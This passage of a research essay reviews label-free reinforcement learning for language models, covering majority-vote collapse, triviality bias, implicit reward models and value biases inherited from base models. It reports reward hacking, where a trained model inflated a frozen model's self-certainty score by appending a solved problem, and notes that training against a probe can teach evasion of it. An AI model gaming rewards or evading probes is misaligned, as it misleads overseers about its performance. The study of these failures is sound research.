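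Later work found that training on majority votes can undo its early gains. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen3 models improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. When a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes the model give that answer more often, so it is more likely to win again. The votes became less accurate before the models' performance dropped sharply, and leaving out the wrong votes kept training stable.

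Sampling more answers would help only a little. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong by chance, because the sample was small, from votes that are wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of error.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why majority voting works as well as it does despite wrong votes. A model learns from many problems at once, and all of them change the same weights. At the batch sizes they studied, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many other wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

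If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows in proportion to √B, where B is the number of problems in a batch. The useful part of the update has a direction shared across problems, so in large batches it grows in proportion to B. Going from 64 problems to 256 therefore roughly halves the error relative to the useful part, however often the votes are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting correct labels. They compared the resulting direction of training with the correct one, using a cosine adjusted for sampling noise. Reversing about 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at 1. Reversing the same share by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones cut it to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way cut it to −0.13, so training pushed slightly away from correct answers. Real majority votes gave cosines of about 1 in all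 five models tested, as the random errors had.

This doesn't contradict the collapse that Wang, Lu and colleagues observed, because Wilson and colleagues studied short runs and their result is about individual steps. Even within 20 steps, training on correct answers improved the model more than majority-vote training did. When the most common of 64 answers counted as the model's answer, the base model solved 74.7% of the test problems. Majority-vote training raised this to 77.2%, and training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

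### From mathematics to morals

Moral errors are more likely to be correlated. If a base model's general representation of good doesn't distinguish good luck from good conduct, the model will favour lucky characters across many stories. If its training text mostly excuses some form of cruelty, most of its answers about that cruelty will be wrong in the same way. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where the same misconception affects many problems.

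Results on safety are consistent with this. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that majority-vote training made models safer if they already refused most harmful requests, and more harmful if they already complied with most of them.

Label-free training might still work for everyday cases. Base models give conventional verdicts on most of them, and their mistakes may be specific to individual stories. Researchers could check this by running Wilson and colleagues' comparison on ETHICS and measuring whether the votes that disagree with its labels share a direction.

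Failures are also harder to detect in moral judgment than in mathematics, where a developer can compare a sample of answers with the correct ones and stop training when accuracy drops. If a model's moral answers were converging on the same mistake, the model would become more confident and more consistent, which would look like progress.

### Probable text and good text

The endogenous reward from the previous section ranks finished answers by their probability. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, studied how this kind of reward affects open-ended writing, which has no single right answer. They fine-tuned a model on good writing, then rewarded each token by its log-probability under that model.

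Suppose the fine-tuned model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A writer who follows those probabilities earns an average reward of

0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −1.03

A writer who always picks the first word gets a reward of log 0.5 = −0.69. No mixture of the three words gets a higher average reward, because that average is a weighted average of their log-probabilities, and −0.69 is the highest. Training therefore pushes the model towards predictable, formulaic text. Wang, Hou and colleagues call this tendency triviality bias.

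The bias didn't make the reward useless. It raised a fine-tuned Qwen model's score on a long-form writing benchmark from 83.1 to 84.5, although AI models did the scoring and may not mind a formula as much as readers do. A corrected reward reached 86.3. With π_b and π_s as a token's probability before and after fine-tuning on good writing, it is

log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s / π_b)

where k and λ are positive constants. The added term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and shrinks towards zero for tokens that are already nearly certain.

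The correction depends on good writing chosen by people or other models, so it still involves supervision. A moral version would need a collection of good moral writing, and whoever chose it would supply much of the judgment. Without a correction, the model would likely answer moral questions with platitudes, since "it's important to consider everyone's feelings" is a probable answer to almost any of them.

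### Wording and meaning

Probability also depends heavily on wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden state at the end of an answer by a learned vector, much like a linear probe. An implicit reward model instead uses

r = c log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

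where π is the trained model's probability, π₀ is the original model's, and c is a positive constant. Both learn from the same comparisons.

In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Both kinds were trained to prefer four answers expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, and both had perfect accuracy on new prompts with the same answers. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

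The implicit models fell below chance because raising the probability of one answer can lower the probability of others. Making "I agree" more likely, for example, can make "Absolutely, yes" less likely, since both could begin the same reply. An explicit model doesn't have this trade-off, and raising its reward for one answer also raises its reward for a paraphrase with similar hidden states. Razin and colleagues found that hidden states already grouped the paraphrases correctly in about 97% of cases in base models and in all cases in post-trained ones.

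They also tested the theory that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once, implicit models recognised correct routes 99% of the time but could not produce any.

The results for practical tasks were less one-sided. Explicit models generally did better on paraphrased or translated chat answers, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code. So a verdict read from hidden states is more likely to hold up when answers are reworded, but it may not work on new subjects. Reward models that use the probability of "Yes" after the question "Is this a good answer?" behaved much like the explicit ones, which is a reason to prompt a base model for a verdict rather than score how likely it was to write the answer.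 But these reward models all learned from labelled preferences, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about label-free rewards.

### Freedom and love

Even a verdict that tracks meaning perfectly would reflect the values of the model it comes from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and variations on it. Two of the models came from the same developer and had the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

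Among the ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. In answers about the greatest thing, the models also differed on moral foundations, with Llama's ranking words about authority and fairness higher and Gemma's ranking words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

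Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the base models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, so it doesn't come only from post-training. They also compared post-trained versions using

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. Weighting by the average probability keeps out words that neither model would ever write. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

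Preference data shrank the gap between reward models. The researchers trained reward models from post-trained Llama and Gemma on identical sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between the two, but didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of them. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text.

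One-word answers are a crude measure of values. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may still penalize fraud as heavily as one that does the reverse. The difference would matter more when the two values conflict, as in deciding whether to help an adult do something legal but dangerous. A label-free reward has no human comparisons to reduce this difference, so the choice of base model could decide such cases.

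The judgment a label-free reward teaches would therefore reflect a mix of writers rather than any one person. It would depend on which writers the developer collected, how much of each, and which of them the model treats as typical when asked for a verdict. The person who writes the question would still have some control over it. A sensible precaution would be to build a separate reward from each of several base models and have people judge the cases where the rewards disagree. Agreement would be less reassuring, because models that learn from much of the same web text may share the same mistakes.

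### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

A developer can also compute the reward from a frozen copy of the base model, as Prasad and colleagues did with their probes on post-trained Gemma. Training then changes the text being scored but not the frozen copy, so the rotation of harm directions during post-training doesn't affect the probe. Because the scoring stays fixed, the reward also can't gradually shift to give high scores to whatever the assistant has started to write.

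Freezing the base model that computes the reward doesn't stop the model in training from finding text that the base model misjudges. Zhao, Kang and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward, computed either by a frozen base model or by the model in training. With the frozen base model, the model in training learned around step 100 to inflate its score by appending another problem, already solved, to its answer. Its answers suddenly became longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training computed the reward. More generally, training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe.

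A frozen reader can also become less informative without being exploited. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Wilson and colleagues labelled the same problems using votes from the original base model and from the current model. The base model's votes were nearly as accurate (33% versus 35%) but delivered only 63% of the useful update, versus 98% for the current model's.

In mathematics, these results favour updating the reader. The choice is harder for morality, because a reader that changes with the assistant could drift in the same direction, and the majority-vote collapse happened when the current model supplied the votes. The assistant can exploit a frozen reader's errors, but people can look for those errors in advance.

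Using a different model as the frozen reader avoids some of the circularity. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, rewarded small models for answers to which a frozen Gemma model assigned high probability. In comparisons scored by AI judges, the trained models beat the untrained ones 52.5% to 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half. One small Qwen model scored 55.8% when its reader had random weights and 70.0% with the best real reader, so most of the improvement came from the reader's own training.

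That reader was post-trained, however, so the probabilities it assigned to answers already reflected Google's choices about how an assistant should behave. The method also pushes the trained model towards writing like the reader. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no sign of a collapse into the reader's style, but they didn't test long training runs, where overoptimization would be most likely to appear.

Stopping early is the simplest protection, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect. But the reward keeps rising after the model starts getting worse, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. A few trusted labels can be used to find that point. They can also be used to correct the training directly. Wang, Lu and colleagues obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems, choosing those where they predicted a wrong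 majority vote would do the most harm. This worked better than majority voting alone and closed much of the gap to training with correct answers for every problem. For moral questions, people would have to provide the labels.
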